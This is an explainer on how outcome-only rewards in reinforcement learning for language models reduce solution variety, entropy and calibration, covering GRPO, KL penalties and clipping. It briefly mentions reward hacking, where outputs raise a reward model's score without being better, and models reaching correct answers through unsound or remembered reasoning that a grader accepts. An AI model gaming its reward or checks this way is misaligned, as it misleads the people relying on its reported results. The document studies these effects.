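# How rewarding only final answers affects what language models explore and attend to

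## What it means to reward only the final answer

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes a solution, and the program compares the final answer with a stored one or, for code, runs a set of tests. If the check passes, training makes the model more likely to write that solution again. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of language models, named the method. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a model called R1-Zero that was trained this way without worked solutions to imitate. During training, its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

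In this kind of training, a solution scores one if its final answer is correct and zero otherwise. The score doesn't depend on how the model reached the answer or how confident it sounded, so a lucky guess scores the same as an elegant derivation. Researchers have therefore asked whether a model trained this way writes less varied solutions, persists with failing approaches, misjudges its own accuracy, or overlooks useful information that the task did not direct it to.

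### Policy, attempt, reward

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. At each position, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and software randomly draws the next token according to those probabilities. The model seen as this set of probabilities is called a policy. One complete response to a problem is an attempt (papers also say rollout or trajectory). Because the draws are random, eight attempts at the same problem usually produce eight different texts.

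An outcome reward depends only on how the attempt ends. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, defines it as a function that equals 1 when a verifier accepts the answer and 0 otherwise. A process reward instead scores the intermediate steps. R1-Zero's training combined an outcome reward with an equally weighted reward for putting its reasoning inside the right tags, but neither reward judged the reasoning itself.

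Supervised fine-tuning, the older and simpler method, trains the model to imitate finished solutions by raising the probability of each token in them. RLVR raises the probability only of text the model has already produced. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, concludes that reinforcement learning "cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes", and recommends a short round of imitation first when the model never succeeds on its own.

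Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is more closely related. People compare pairs of answers, a network called a reward model learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and the policy is trained on that network's score. The Tulu 3 team kept the RLHF objective but replaced the reward model with a checking function. Like the checker, a reward model usually gives a single score at the last token, but it rates the whole text on a scale, including tone and layout, while the checker only marks the answer right or wrong. The reward model's rating can also be mistaken. DeepSeek did not use reward models for R1-Zero's reasoning tasks because it had found them prone to reward hacking, in which outputs raise the score without being any better.

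Many released models are trained in both ways. R1, the successor to R1-Zero, was trained with programmatic checks for mathematics, code and logic, and with preference-based reward models for general requests. The preference rewards were used only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its second stage. If a model like that is narrow, either kind of training could be the cause. A fair test has to compare it with its base model, meaning the model just before the reinforcement learning under discussion.

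### One update, worked through

A reward of 1 means little unless we know how hard the problem was. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm behind much early RLHF, therefore trains another large network to predict the policy's expected reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which needs less compute because it instead compares each attempt's reward with those of the model's other attempts at the same problem.

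Suppose the model writes eight attempts at one problem and two of them end in the right answer. The rewards are two ones and six zeros, so the mean is 0.25. The spread, measured as the standard deviation, is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the mean, divided by the spread:

- for the two correct attempts, (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73
- for the six wrong attempts, (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58

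The update then goes through the attempts token by token. It pushes up the probability of every token in a correct attempt with a weight of 1.73, and pushes down every token in a wrong attempt with a weight of 0.58. A wrong attempt may contain nine sound steps and one slip of arithmetic, and all ten get the same downward push. (The original formula also divides each attempt's contribution by its length, so a token in a long attempt moves less than a token in a short one.)

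The eight advantages add up to zero. More generally, if a share p of the group is correct, each success gets an advantage of +√((1 − p)/p) and each failure gets −√(p/(1 − p)). A single success among eight gets +2.65, and a single failure gets −2.65. A success is reinforced more when correct answers to that problem are rarer, regardless of how rare its method is, so the reward alone does not preserve a second correct approach.

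Two mechanisms limit how far training moves the model. Clipping compares a token's current probability with its probability when the attempt was written, and stops pushing it further once the ratio leaves a set range, typically about 20% either way according to Verma. The KL penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. *DéjàQ* (2026), a paper on generating training problems, describes RLVR as maximizing the expected reward minus β times the divergence between the policy and a reference model, usually the base model. The DeepSeekMath version estimates the divergence at each token as ρ − log ρ − 1, where ρ is the reference model's probability for the token divided by the current model's. The estimate is zero if the probability hasn't changed, about 0.19 if training has doubled it, and about 0.64 if training has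 quadrupled it.

The strength of the KL penalty varies greatly between recipes. DeepSeekMath set its coefficient, β, at 0.04. R1-Zero used 0.001, and DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty limited recent drift rather than total distance from the starting model. Other groups drop the penalty altogether, so results reported as RLVR come from models that were constrained to very different degrees.

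### When a group agrees

If all eight attempts are right or all eight are wrong, each reward equals the mean (1 or 0), so every advantage is zero. The reward then produces no update, and only the KL penalty can move the model. Verma reports a first run in which the reward stayed at exactly zero for 156 steps because the model never solved the task.

The model's success rate determines how likely a group of attempts is to be mixed, with both correct and incorrect answers, and therefore usable for training. With eight attempts, a problem that the model solves one time in four gives a mixed group about 90% of the time, compared with less than 8% for a problem it solves one time in a hundred. Most of the training signal therefore comes from problems the model already solves in a fair share of its attempts. Sparse signal can still be enough. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on hard competition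 mathematics, Verma saw zero reward on 70% of steps and nearly stopped the run, although the model was learning steadily from the mixed groups.

### Right answers from bad reasoning

A grader that checks only the final answer will pass some solutions that a teacher would fail. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had annotators read solutions with correct answers from a small model trained on outcome rewards, and sorted the unsound ones into six types. One type is numerical coincidence, as when a solver cancels the 6s in 16/64 and gets 1/4. Another is the "miracle step", where the right expression appears after muddled reasoning without being derived.

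Mang and colleagues suggest that the model often partly remembered these answers from its earlier training, rather than reaching them by luck. When the same model had to answer with no reasoning, the correct answer was among its 64 likeliest candidates for 83% of the miracle-step problems, against 63% for the other types. They also tested four leading models of 2025 on 32 questions that the small model had only ever got right through unsound reasoning. Between 13.8% (GPT-5) and 48% (o4-mini) of the correct answers rested on faulty reasoning. Those questions were hand-picked to be tricky, so the rates are a poor guide to ordinary use.

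*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) uses a less biased sample of 237 solutions by three frontier models to hard physics questions. Of these, 154 reached the correct answer and would earn the same outcome reward, but 24 of the 154 (about 16%) contained a false step. The models made these errors unprompted, and the count includes any false claim in the working, whether or not the answer depended on it.

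The harm from rewarding sound and unsound methods equally for a correct answer depends on how often each method succeeds. A guess that is right one time in eight gets a positive advantage once and a negative one seven times, so over many groups a sound method that succeeds more often should win out. But a remembered answer is just as reliable as a sound method, so the reward doesn't favor the sound one. Mang and colleagues argue that outcome training reinforces the shortcut in this case.

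### Four things that could narrow

"Narrowing" can refer to at least four changes, and the literature measures them with different instruments.

The most studied effect is that repeated attempts at the same problem become more alike. One measure of this variety is token entropy, which is −Σ p log p over the vocabulary at each position. Researchers average it over positions. Entropy is 0.69 when two tokens are equally likely, 0.33 when they split 90–10, and zero when one token is certain.

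The other common measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) gives the usual way to estimate it. If c of n attempts are correct, the estimate is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For the group above, with n = 8 and c = 2, pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or 0.79. The simpler formula, 1 − (1 − 0.25)⁴, gives 0.68 and underestimates pass@k on average. Extra attempts help only if they differ, so pass@k at large k partly measures variety. Chen and colleagues' code model solved 28.8% of problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with a hundred. When k is in the hundreds or thousands, the share of problems solved at least once is often called coverage.

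Even these measures of variety can move in opposite directions. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, sampled 32 responses per question from models before and after RLVR, and measured both token entropy and answer entropy, which applies the same formula to the final answers. In ProRL, a small model with an unusually long training run, token entropy rose from 0.44 to 0.52 while answer entropy fell from 1.30 to 0.66. Token entropy also rose and answer entropy fell in DAPO-32B, a larger model. Both measures fell in three other models. So a model can become less certain of its next word while its final answers become more uniform. Training is meant to produce some of that uniformity, since accuracy rose in every comparison and answers should converge when a question has one right answer.

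A model can explore more alternatives within each attempt even as its attempts become more alike. DeepSeek reports that R1-Zero's responses came to include more checking and more exploration of other approaches as training went on. A model could still try substitution, switch to factoring, and do exactly that in all eight attempts.

A model is well calibrated if its stated or implied confidence matches how often it is right, so that answers given at 70% confidence are correct 70% of the time. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by group size. Calibration need not track the variety of a model's answers, since a model that always gives the same answer can still attach an accurate confidence of 70% to it. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that a 0/1 reward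 gives a lucky guess the same reward as a well-founded answer, and gives nothing for either an error or an admission of ignorance. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way on a question-answering dataset, its calibration error fell from 0.53 to 0.37 on that dataset but rose from 0.40 to 0.46 on others.

The last candidate is the use of information that the model was not looking for. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) planted complete solutions in the working environments of AI agents, then measured how often the agents found them and how often they acted on them. On a set of command-line tasks, agents found the solution in 79–81% of runs and opened or used it in 37–50%. Pass@k on ordinary tasks would not reveal this gap, since an agent can solve a task without using a solution available in its environment. The result is not evidence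 that outcome rewards cause the gap, because the paper's training comparison varied the data used for supervised fine-tuning and did not test RLVR.

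## Why a right-or-wrong reward does not protect variety

Suppose a problem has three correct solutions. One model always writes the same solution, and another picks among the three at random. Both earn an average reward of 1 because their answers always pass the check. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) describes the reward as completely flat across all models that are always right, whatever mix of correct solutions they produce.

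A right-or-wrong reward neither favors nor penalizes variety. Whether variety survives depends on the rest of training: the model's initial tendencies, the KL penalty, how the algorithm turns rewards into updates, and chance. Researchers disagree about which of these factors reduce variety, and most of the disagreement concerns the KL penalty.

### The best possible model under a KL penalty

Write a(y) for the base model's probability of producing response y, q(y) for the trained model's, and r(y) for the reward. Training with a penalty of strength β maximizes

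average reward under q − β × KL(q‖a), where KL(q‖a) = Σ q(y) log [q(y)/a(y)].

Putting both terms under one sum gives −β Σ q(y) log [q(y) / (a(y) e^(r(y)/β))]. Apart from a constant, this is −β times the divergence between q and a distribution proportional to a(y) e^(r(y)/β). A divergence is never negative, and it reaches zero only when the two distributions match. The best possible model is therefore

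p(y) = a(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Dymetman calls this the tilted distribution. With a 0/1 reward, the tilt multiplies the probability of every correct response by the same factor, e^(1/β), and then rescales. If the base model is right half the time, the optimum is right 73% of the time at β = 1, 88% at β = 0.5 and 99.995% at β = 0.1. The same β means different things on different problems: an optimum that is right 90% of the time requires a β of 0.45 if the base model succeeds on half its attempts, but 0.23 if it succeeds on a tenth.

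As β shrinks towards zero, the probability of a wrong response also falls towards zero, leaving the base model conditioned on being correct. Dymetman calls this limit the filtered model. Sampling from the base model and throwing away the wrong answers gives the same distribution. Correct answers keep their relative odds, so one that was twice as likely as another stays twice as likely. Of all the models that are always right, the filtered model is the closest to the base model, with a divergence of −log of the base model's success rate (0.69 for a success rate of one half). A model that reached this limit would be right on every attempt at its training problems, and its attempts would be as varied as the base model's correct ones.

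### Five possible answers

Dymetman illustrates the trouble using an example problem with five possible outputs. The base model gives them probabilities of 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25, and the first three are correct. The filtered model gives the same outputs probabilities of 0.20, 0.44, 0.36, 0 and 0.

Candidate A is right 93% of the time, and moving 7% of its probability would turn it into the filtered model. Candidate B, with probabilities of (0.05, 0.05, 0.88, 0.01, 0.01), is right 98% of the time, but it puts 88% of its probability on one answer, and 54% would have to move to match the filtered model. Another candidate always gives the first answer, which is the correct answer with the lowest probability under the base model. The last three columns show each candidate's average reward minus β times its divergence from the base model.

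| Candidate | Share correct | Divergence from base | Score at β = 0.1 | Score at β = 0.04 | Score at β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered model | 1.00 | 0.693 | 0.931 | 0.972 | 0.9993 |
| A (varied) | 0.93 | 0.441 | 0.886 | 0.912 | 0.9296 |
| B (concentrated) | 0.98 | 1.223 | 0.858 | 0.931 | 0.9788 |
| Always the first answer | 1.00 | 2.303 | 0.770 | 0.908 | 0.9977 |

B earns 0.05 more reward than A, and its divergence is 0.782 larger. B therefore scores higher when 0.05 exceeds 0.782β, or when β is below about 0.064. DeepSeekMath used 0.04 and R1-Zero used 0.001, both below this threshold. At 0.001, the model that repeats one correct answer and drops the other two scores only 0.0016 less than the filtered model.

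The penalty protects variety of wording much better than variety of strategy. Real responses can run to thousands of tokens, and the base model gives any one exact text a minuscule probability, so repeating a text word for word would add far more divergence than these figures suggest. But if a model keeps one method in its usual range of wordings and abandons the others, the additional divergence is only −log of that method's share of the base model's correct attempts. For a method with a 20% share, this is 1.6, the same as the gap between the first and last rows of the table.

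### Why training misses the filtered model

The filtered model has the highest score in every column of the table, so a perfect optimizer with no limits on the model would find it. Dymetman argues that language models often cannot represent it. A language model writes from left to right, so to match the filtered model it would have to adjust the probability of each possible next token by the chance that continuing from that token leads to a correct answer. Memorizing one correct response is much easier, since the model needs only the right next token at each position. If a language model cannot match the filtered model, training can only reach imperfect candidates like A and B, and when β is small, which one scores higher depends almost entirely on accuracy. Dymetman presents this as a qualitative prediction, not a theorem.

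A toy experiment shows this loss of variety. Responses are three tokens long, with three possible tokens, and a response is correct if its first and last tokens match. Nine of the 27 possible responses are correct, and the base model produces a correct one about 35% of the time. The trained model can see only the previous token, so it can't see the first when it writes the third. At β = 0.5, it still spreads its probability over about 19 sequences. At β = 0.2, 97% of the probability is on 000, 111 and 222, which the model can produce by copying the previous token. At β = 0.1, 97% is on 000 alone.

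The model's limits explain why it narrowed to three sequences, but not why it then narrowed to one. Even with its short memory, the model could divide its probability among the three repeated sequences and always be correct. That would keep it closer to the base model than any single sequence does, so it would score higher at every positive β, but gradient ascent did not find this solution. Dymetman saw a related failure after removing the memory limit, when the model could match the filtered model. At small β, training from the base model still collapsed because the early push towards correctness led to a nearly single-answer solution. Starting from a solution found at a moderate β prevented much of the collapse, so the result depends on the path training takes as well as on which solution scores highest.

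### How a small lead grows

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation of why the route tends towards one answer. They study a model that simply picks an outcome from a list and adjusts each outcome's score by gradient ascent on the average reward. For any two outcomes i and j, they prove that

rate of change of log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢAᵢ − pⱼAⱼ,

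where p is an outcome's probability and A its advantage. Two correct answers have the same advantage, but the model samples the likelier one more often and so reinforces it more often. Its lead grows, and the larger lead brings still more reinforcement.

For example, a model might start by giving two correct answers 30% and 20% probability and one wrong answer 50%. If its probabilities follow the equation until it is right 99% of the time, the two correct answers end up at about 82% and 17%. The filtered model would have kept their original ratio, at 60% and 40%. Past 99% accuracy, the drift becomes very slow because advantages shrink towards zero as accuracy nears 100%.

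Sinha and colleagues' theorem assumes one particular kind of update, so it doesn't support their broader conclusion that maximizing expected reward inevitably causes collapse, whatever the algorithm. Under the natural gradient, a standard alternative that measures steps by how much they change the probabilities, the log-ratio changes at a rate of Aᵢ − Aⱼ, which is zero for two correct answers. The paper's abstract describes something like this second equation, though its theorem proves the first. Both equations describe a language model only loosely, because it shares its parameters across all responses. Still, the feedback loop would explain the collapse in Dymetman's unrestricted toy model, where neither the reward nor the penalty favored a single answer.

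Their remedy, inverse-probability scaling, divides each attempt's reward by the probability of its outcome, which they estimate in practice from the outcome's frequency within the group. Suppose four of eight attempts give correct answer X, one gives correct answer Y, and three are wrong. An ordinary reward gives all five correct attempts the same advantage, so X gets four times as much total reinforcement as Y. After scaling, each X attempt earns 1/0.5 = 2 and the Y attempt earns 1/0.125 = 8. The group's mean is 2, so each X attempt has an advantage of zero, the Y attempt has +6, and each wrong attempt has −2, before GRPO divides by the spread of the group's rewards. In the idealized version, training converges to a policy that makes every correct outcome equally likely. A floor on the estimated frequency keeps very rare outcomes from producing enormous rewards.

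The team tested this by training Gemma-3 4B, a small Google model, on HypoSpace, a set of puzzles with several valid answers that a program can list in full. They measured the share of valid answers found by repeated sampling. Compared with ordinary GRPO, scaling raised this share from 16% to 44% for causal graphs, from 32% to 90% for block structures, and from 10% to 61% for Boolean expressions. These gains are large, but the comparison omits the untrained model, so it doesn't show how much variety GRPO had destroyed. The method is also sensitive to its settings. With the same floor, the share found for causal graphs was 44% with groups of 16 attempts and 26% with groups of 32.

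Scaling protects variety only between attempts that count as different outcomes. In another of their tests, an agent on a grid could reach one goal by 35 paths and an equally rewarded goal by 7. With ordinary GRPO, the agent found both goals early on but ended up going almost exclusively to the first. With scaling, it kept going to both goals but still settled on a few paths to each. If the final answer defines the outcome, a mathematics problem with one correct final answer has only one correct outcome. Every correct attempt would then earn the same scaled reward whatever method it used, so scaling would not protect a second method.

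### The dispute over the KL penalty

The penalty gives only a weak guarantee against collapse. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) correctly proves that the penalized optimum gives every output a probability above zero, provided the base model does, and concludes that the model cannot collapse. But a probability above zero can still be as small as one in a trillion.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, start from the same tilted distribution but reach nearly the opposite conclusion. Their first concern is unequal rewards. If the base model is equally likely to produce two responses whose rewards differ by 0.1, then at β = 0.001 the higher-reward response becomes e^100 (more than 10^43) times as likely as the other. A pure 0/1 reward creates this gap only between right and wrong answers. But many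 training recipes add small bonuses for things like format or length, and those could create equally large gaps between correct answers.

Their other concern applies to any 0/1 reward. Equally rewarded answers keep the base model's odds relative to each other at every β, so lowering the penalty never makes a rare correct answer more common relative to a frequent one. If the base model writes one correct solution 15 times as often as another, the ratio is still 15 to 1 at the optimum, according to both papers. Dymetman finds the filtered model attractive because of this property, which Dymetman counts as preserving variety. GX-Chen and colleagues count it as collapse because they want every good answer to be likely.

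Their theory does not fully explain their own experiment. They asked Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to output a random 1 or 2, and rewarded both answers equally. With penalties from 0.001 to 0.03, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up giving a single answer. Most settled on 1, which the base model preferred. The runs that settled on 2 cannot have reached the optimum, since the optimum never reverses the base model's preference between equally rewarded answers. Something during training must have pushed them there, as the feedback loop described by Sinha and colleagues would.

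GX-Chen and colleagues propose changing the reward so that the optimal distribution is even across correct answers. Their method finds the highest probability that the base model assigns to any correct response in the batch. Every other correct response gets a bonus of β times the log of the ratio of that probability to its own. In the five-answer example, the first answer would earn a bonus of β × log(0.22/0.10), or 0.79β. Substituting these bonuses into the tilted distribution cancels the base model's probabilities, so all three correct answers become equally likely. In the test with 1 and 2, many runs with the bonus learned to give both answers about equally often. However, an even spread isn't always desirable, because the bonus would also promote rare solutions that reach the right answer through unsound reasoning.

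Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, accept the filtered model as the right target but attribute the problem to how training measures distance from it. KL divergence is not symmetric. The penalized objective uses the reverse form, which averages over the trained model's responses, so a correct answer that the model has stopped writing has little effect on it. The forward form averages over the target's responses and grows without limit as the model's probability for any one of them approaches zero. Kruszewski and colleagues therefore train directly towards the filtered model, using measures between the two forms.

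Against this general view, GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the direction matters only when the model is too rigid to match its target, since a flexible enough model reaches the same optimum either way. The disagreement is therefore about whether a language model can represent the filtered distribution. Dymetman, a co-author of the Kruszewski paper, thinks it usually cannot. Kruszewski and colleagues leave open whether the limits of the model or the dynamics of training matter more.

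The penalty in working code may differ from the one in these derivations. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, examined common ways of implementing it. GRPO puts its token-by-token estimate directly into the training loss. The estimate has the correct average value but the wrong gradient, so training doesn't optimize the stated objective. A simpler estimate, the log of the ratio between the two models' probabilities, has an average gradient of zero when placed in the loss, so it adds noise but no penalty. Subtracting that log-ratio from the reward gives the correct gradient and produced more accurate models in their tests, though they did not measure variety.

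### Training without the penalty

According to Dymetman, advocates of dropping the penalty argue that it holds a model back too much when the model needs to learn long chains of reasoning. But setting β to zero is different in principle from making it very small. With any positive β, the filtered model still ranks above every other model that is always right. At zero they all tie again, and "no safeguard remains to preserve diversity", as Kruszewski and colleagues write.

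In practice, a weak penalty may differ little from none. The Qwen runs collapsed even with a penalty, and the GRPO runs that recovered so few answers on HypoSpace also had one. A strong penalty does appear to help. Kruszewski and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write proofs in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check, and tested it on 200 theorems. With β at 0.1 and 256 attempts per theorem, the trained model failed to prove only three theorems that the base model could prove. GRPO without a penalty lost more of these theorems but improved single-attempt accuracy more. On one theorem that they examined closely, all 16 proofs sampled from the model trained without a penalty were identical.

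## How the model's choices become more certain during training

RLVR usually makes a model more certain of each token it writes, and most of the change comes early. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 open models on mathematics and coding problems for 2,400 update steps, with no KL penalty. Token entropy fell almost to zero in every run. On average, 73% of the fall and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 steps. By step 800 both figures had passed 90%, so the last two-thirds of training changed little. Researchers call this fast fall entropy collapse.

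Entropy collapse can stall training because near-identical attempts tend to be all correct or all wrong, which leaves GRPO nothing to learn from. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) describes a GRPO run that had lost most of its entropy after about 175 steps and whose test score stopped rising at around the same point. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) likewise found that faster collapse generally went with worse test results. Both teams got better results when they kept entropy from collapsing, which suggests that the loss of entropy was part of the problem and not only a sign that the model had learned all it could.

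### Which updates lower entropy

A language model computes a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. It exponentiates the logits and rescales the results into probabilities that add up to 1. Raising a token's logit by 0.5 therefore multiplies its probability by e^0.5, or about 1.65, before rescaling. Suppose only three tokens are possible, with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

| Change to one logit | New probabilities | Entropy |
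|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.80 |
| First token up by 0.5 | 0.79, 0.14, 0.07 | 0.64 |
| Third token up by 0.5 | 0.66, 0.19, 0.15 | 0.88 |
| First token down by 0.5 | 0.59, 0.28, 0.14 | 0.94 |
| Third token down by 0.5 | 0.73, 0.21, 0.06 | 0.73 |

Entropy falls when training pushes a likely token up or an unlikely token down, and it rises in the opposite cases. Cui and colleagues express this as a general rule. For a small update,

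change in entropy ≈ −Cov(log p, Δz),

where p is a token's probability before the update and Δz is the change in its logit. The covariance, weighted by the tokens' probabilities, is positive when logits rise more for tokens that were already likely. Raising the first token's logit gives a covariance of 0.156, so the rule predicts an entropy of 0.646, compared with an exact value of 0.640. For a change to a single logit, the break-even probability is e^(−H), where H is the current entropy. Here it is 0.45, so raising the second token would also increase entropy.

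Under the basic policy gradient, a token's logit changes in proportion to its probability times its advantage, so the logits of likely tokens move further than those of unlikely ones with the same advantage. Sinha and colleagues described this feedback loop for two correct answers, and here it operates at every token. The covariance also depends on whether the likely choices are the good ones. Cui and colleagues measured it while training Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, treating each whole response as a single choice. It stayed positive throughout and was largest early on, when entropy was falling fastest. It was also larger on problems that were easy for the model. Their explanation is that the model's most likely responses already tend to be right on such problems, so rewarding correct answers mostly reinforces responses the model was already likely to give.

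Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, compared the rule's predictions with the actual changes in entropy across 44 pairs of successive checkpoints. The rule predicted the right direction for 42 pairs, with a median error of 12.7% in the size of the change. Since the rule is a mathematical approximation that holds for any small change in logits, this mainly confirms that the logit changes were small enough for it to work, and does not establish why the logits changed.

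A very small share of tokens can determine whether the average covariance is positive or negative. Cui and colleagues calculated each token's contribution to the covariance in the first training step of Qwen2.5-7B and found an average of 0.003. The top half averaged 0.152, so the bottom half must have averaged about −0.146, nearly canceling it. The top 0.2% averaged 3.1, adding 0.006 to the overall average, which would otherwise have been negative. Two remedies for entropy collapse, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, therefore restrain only the tokens with high covariance.

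### A formula linking entropy to accuracy

Cui and colleagues found that accuracy and entropy moved together closely enough to fit a simple curve:

R = −a exp(H) + b,

where R is accuracy on held-out problems, H is token entropy, and a and b are constants fitted to each combination of model and data. The quantity exp(H) works as an effective number of equally likely next tokens. When entropy falls from 0.69 to zero, exp(H) falls from 2 to 1 and accuracy rises by a. At zero entropy the model has nothing left to trade, and its accuracy reaches a ceiling of b − a.

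The curve fitted mathematics and coding results for models from four families (Qwen2.5, Mistral, Llama and DeepSeek-Math), with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. When fitted to only the first 36 training steps of the Qwen2.5 models, it predicted accuracy over the next 200 steps with a typical error of 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in coding. Three training algorithms produced the same curve for Qwen2.5-7B, which suggests that the constants depend more on the model and its data than on the algorithm.

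Later experiments suggest that the curve describes only training that does nothing to control entropy. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an entropy bonus that switched on whenever entropy fell below its starting level. After an early dip, entropy stayed near that level for the rest of training. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME kept rising and overtook that of an ordinary run whose entropy had collapsed. If the formula held generally, accuracy would have stayed roughly flat along with entropy.

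Jin and colleagues also calculated rank correlations between entropy and average accuracy on seven benchmarks. The formula implies a strong negative correlation on all seven, but they found one only on LiveCodeBench, a coding test (−0.89). The correlation was positive on the 2024 AIME (0.42) and on an instruction-following test (0.63), and close to zero on the other four.

Cui and colleagues had warned that the relationship might not be universal, because other groups had seen different entropy patterns with other models or with training data not generated by the current policy. Their own KL-Cov runs also departed from the curve, keeping entropy more than ten times higher than ordinary GRPO while reaching better accuracy. Certainty and accuracy tend to rise together in ordinary training, but a model can become more accurate without losing entropy.

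### What clipping adds

Part of the collapse comes from clipping, which limits how far a token's probability can move to about 20% while GRPO makes several updates from one batch of attempts. The upper limit restricts increases for tokens with positive advantages, and the lower limit restricts decreases for tokens with negative ones.

These limits affect rare and common tokens differently. The upper limit never restricts a token with a probability of 0.9, because a 20% increase would take it above 1, but it stops a token at 0.01 from rising further once it reaches 0.012. The upper limit therefore mostly cuts short the gains of rare tokens, which would have raised entropy. The lower limit mostly protects rare tokens from further losses, because a token at 0.01 reaches that limit after its logit drops by about 0.23 relative to the others, while the logit of a token at 0.9 has to drop by 1.25.

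Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) prove in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* that the two limits have these opposite effects in a simplified model where one token dominates each choice. Real models mostly fit that description. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one token had at least 90% of the probability at 78% of positions before training and at 92% after 360 steps.

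Park and colleagues assigned rewards at random to separate the effects of clipping from those of learning. Random rewards are unrelated to which answers are right, so on average they neither raise nor lower entropy, and any consistent change must come from clipping. With the usual 20% limits, the entropy of a small Qwen model still fell, which means that the upper limit had the larger effect. Loosening the upper limit raised entropy, and loosening the lower one reduced it. Random rewards also lowered entropy in Llama and Olmo models. Entropy barely changed in a model with freshly initialized weights. This fits the theory, since such a model gives all tokens nearly equal probability, so none are dominant.

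When the team removed the upper clipping limit, entropy rose under random rewards but fell under real ones. Learning which answers are right therefore reduces entropy on its own. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, test this more cleanly by making only one update from each batch. Token probabilities then cannot move from their original values before the update, so clipping never takes effect. Entropy still fell from about 0.25 to nearly zero, mostly in the first 50 steps, much as it did in standard GRPO with eight updates per batch.

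How much clipping matters seems to depend on the setup. When Jin and colleagues raised the upper limit from 20% to 28%, entropy rose instead of collapsing, but in Park and colleagues' experiment, which used different models and data, it fell even with no upper limit. Jin and colleagues also found that making more updates from each batch sped up the fall under ordinary limits, which the Skywork team reports too, and that training on less varied problems generally left the model with lower entropy.

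### Where in a solution the alternatives disappear

Average token entropy gives every position equal weight, although few positions involve a real choice. After "the square root", the next word is almost certain to be "of", but the start of a solution might lead to algebra or to trial and error. Yu and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Wang and colleagues that a small minority of high-entropy tokens occur where the reasoning could go in different directions, and that these tokens account for most of the gains from training. Average entropy could therefore fall only slightly even if the model stopped using an entire approach.

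Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, used the puzzle Countdown to find where the loss occurs. In Countdown, the player combines given numbers to reach a target, and a computer search can list every valid solution, including those a model never writes. They grouped the solutions by their opening, meaning the first number and operation. For example, a player making 24 from 4, 5, 7 and 9 can open with "4 ×" and continue with either 7 or 9.

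In two training runs, 3-billion-parameter Qwen models became more accurate but found a smaller share of the valid solutions. In a PPO run, accuracy per attempt rose from 5% at step 50 to 29% at step 275, while the share of valid solutions found in 320 attempts fell from 34% to 11%. In a GRPO run, accuracy rose from 12% to 43% and the share fell from 47% to 27%. The decline was not only due to the models failing on harder problems, because the share also fell from 56% to 29% on 58 problems that the PPO model solved at both steps.

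The losses measured under PPO depend on the starting point. Zhou and Li started from step 50 because the base model followed the required format in fewer than 3% of its attempts. Between the base model and step 50, the share of solutions found rose from 10% to 34%. The model could find many more usable solutions after early training, but it lost most of them as training continued.

To see where the loss occurred, Zhou and Li took valid solutions written by the search program and measured the probability the models assigned to each token. Between steps 25 and 275 of the PPO run, the average log-probability of tokens before the first operation fell by 4.5, which makes a typical token about 90 times less likely. For later tokens it fell by 0.28, a factor of 1.3. In the GRPO run, the drops were 8.1 and 0.71. The average drop in log-probability was therefore 16 times larger for tokens before the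 first operation than for later tokens in the PPO run, and 11 times larger in the GRPO run.

The models could still finish many solutions that they no longer started on their own. When Zhou and Li supplied an opening such as "Let me try: 4 ×", the late PPO model solved the problem by that route in 21% of attempts, up from 2% without the hint. Some of that gain is automatic, because the hint places the model on the chosen route, but the step-50 model succeeded only 11% of the time with the same kind of hint. Zhou and Li also supplied 28 openings that the model had used at step 50 but never used in 320 attempts at step 275. The late model completed a valid solution from these openings 53% of the time, about as often as the early model (48%). Asking the late model to use a different method hardly helped, raising the share of solutions found from 11.1% to 12.5%.

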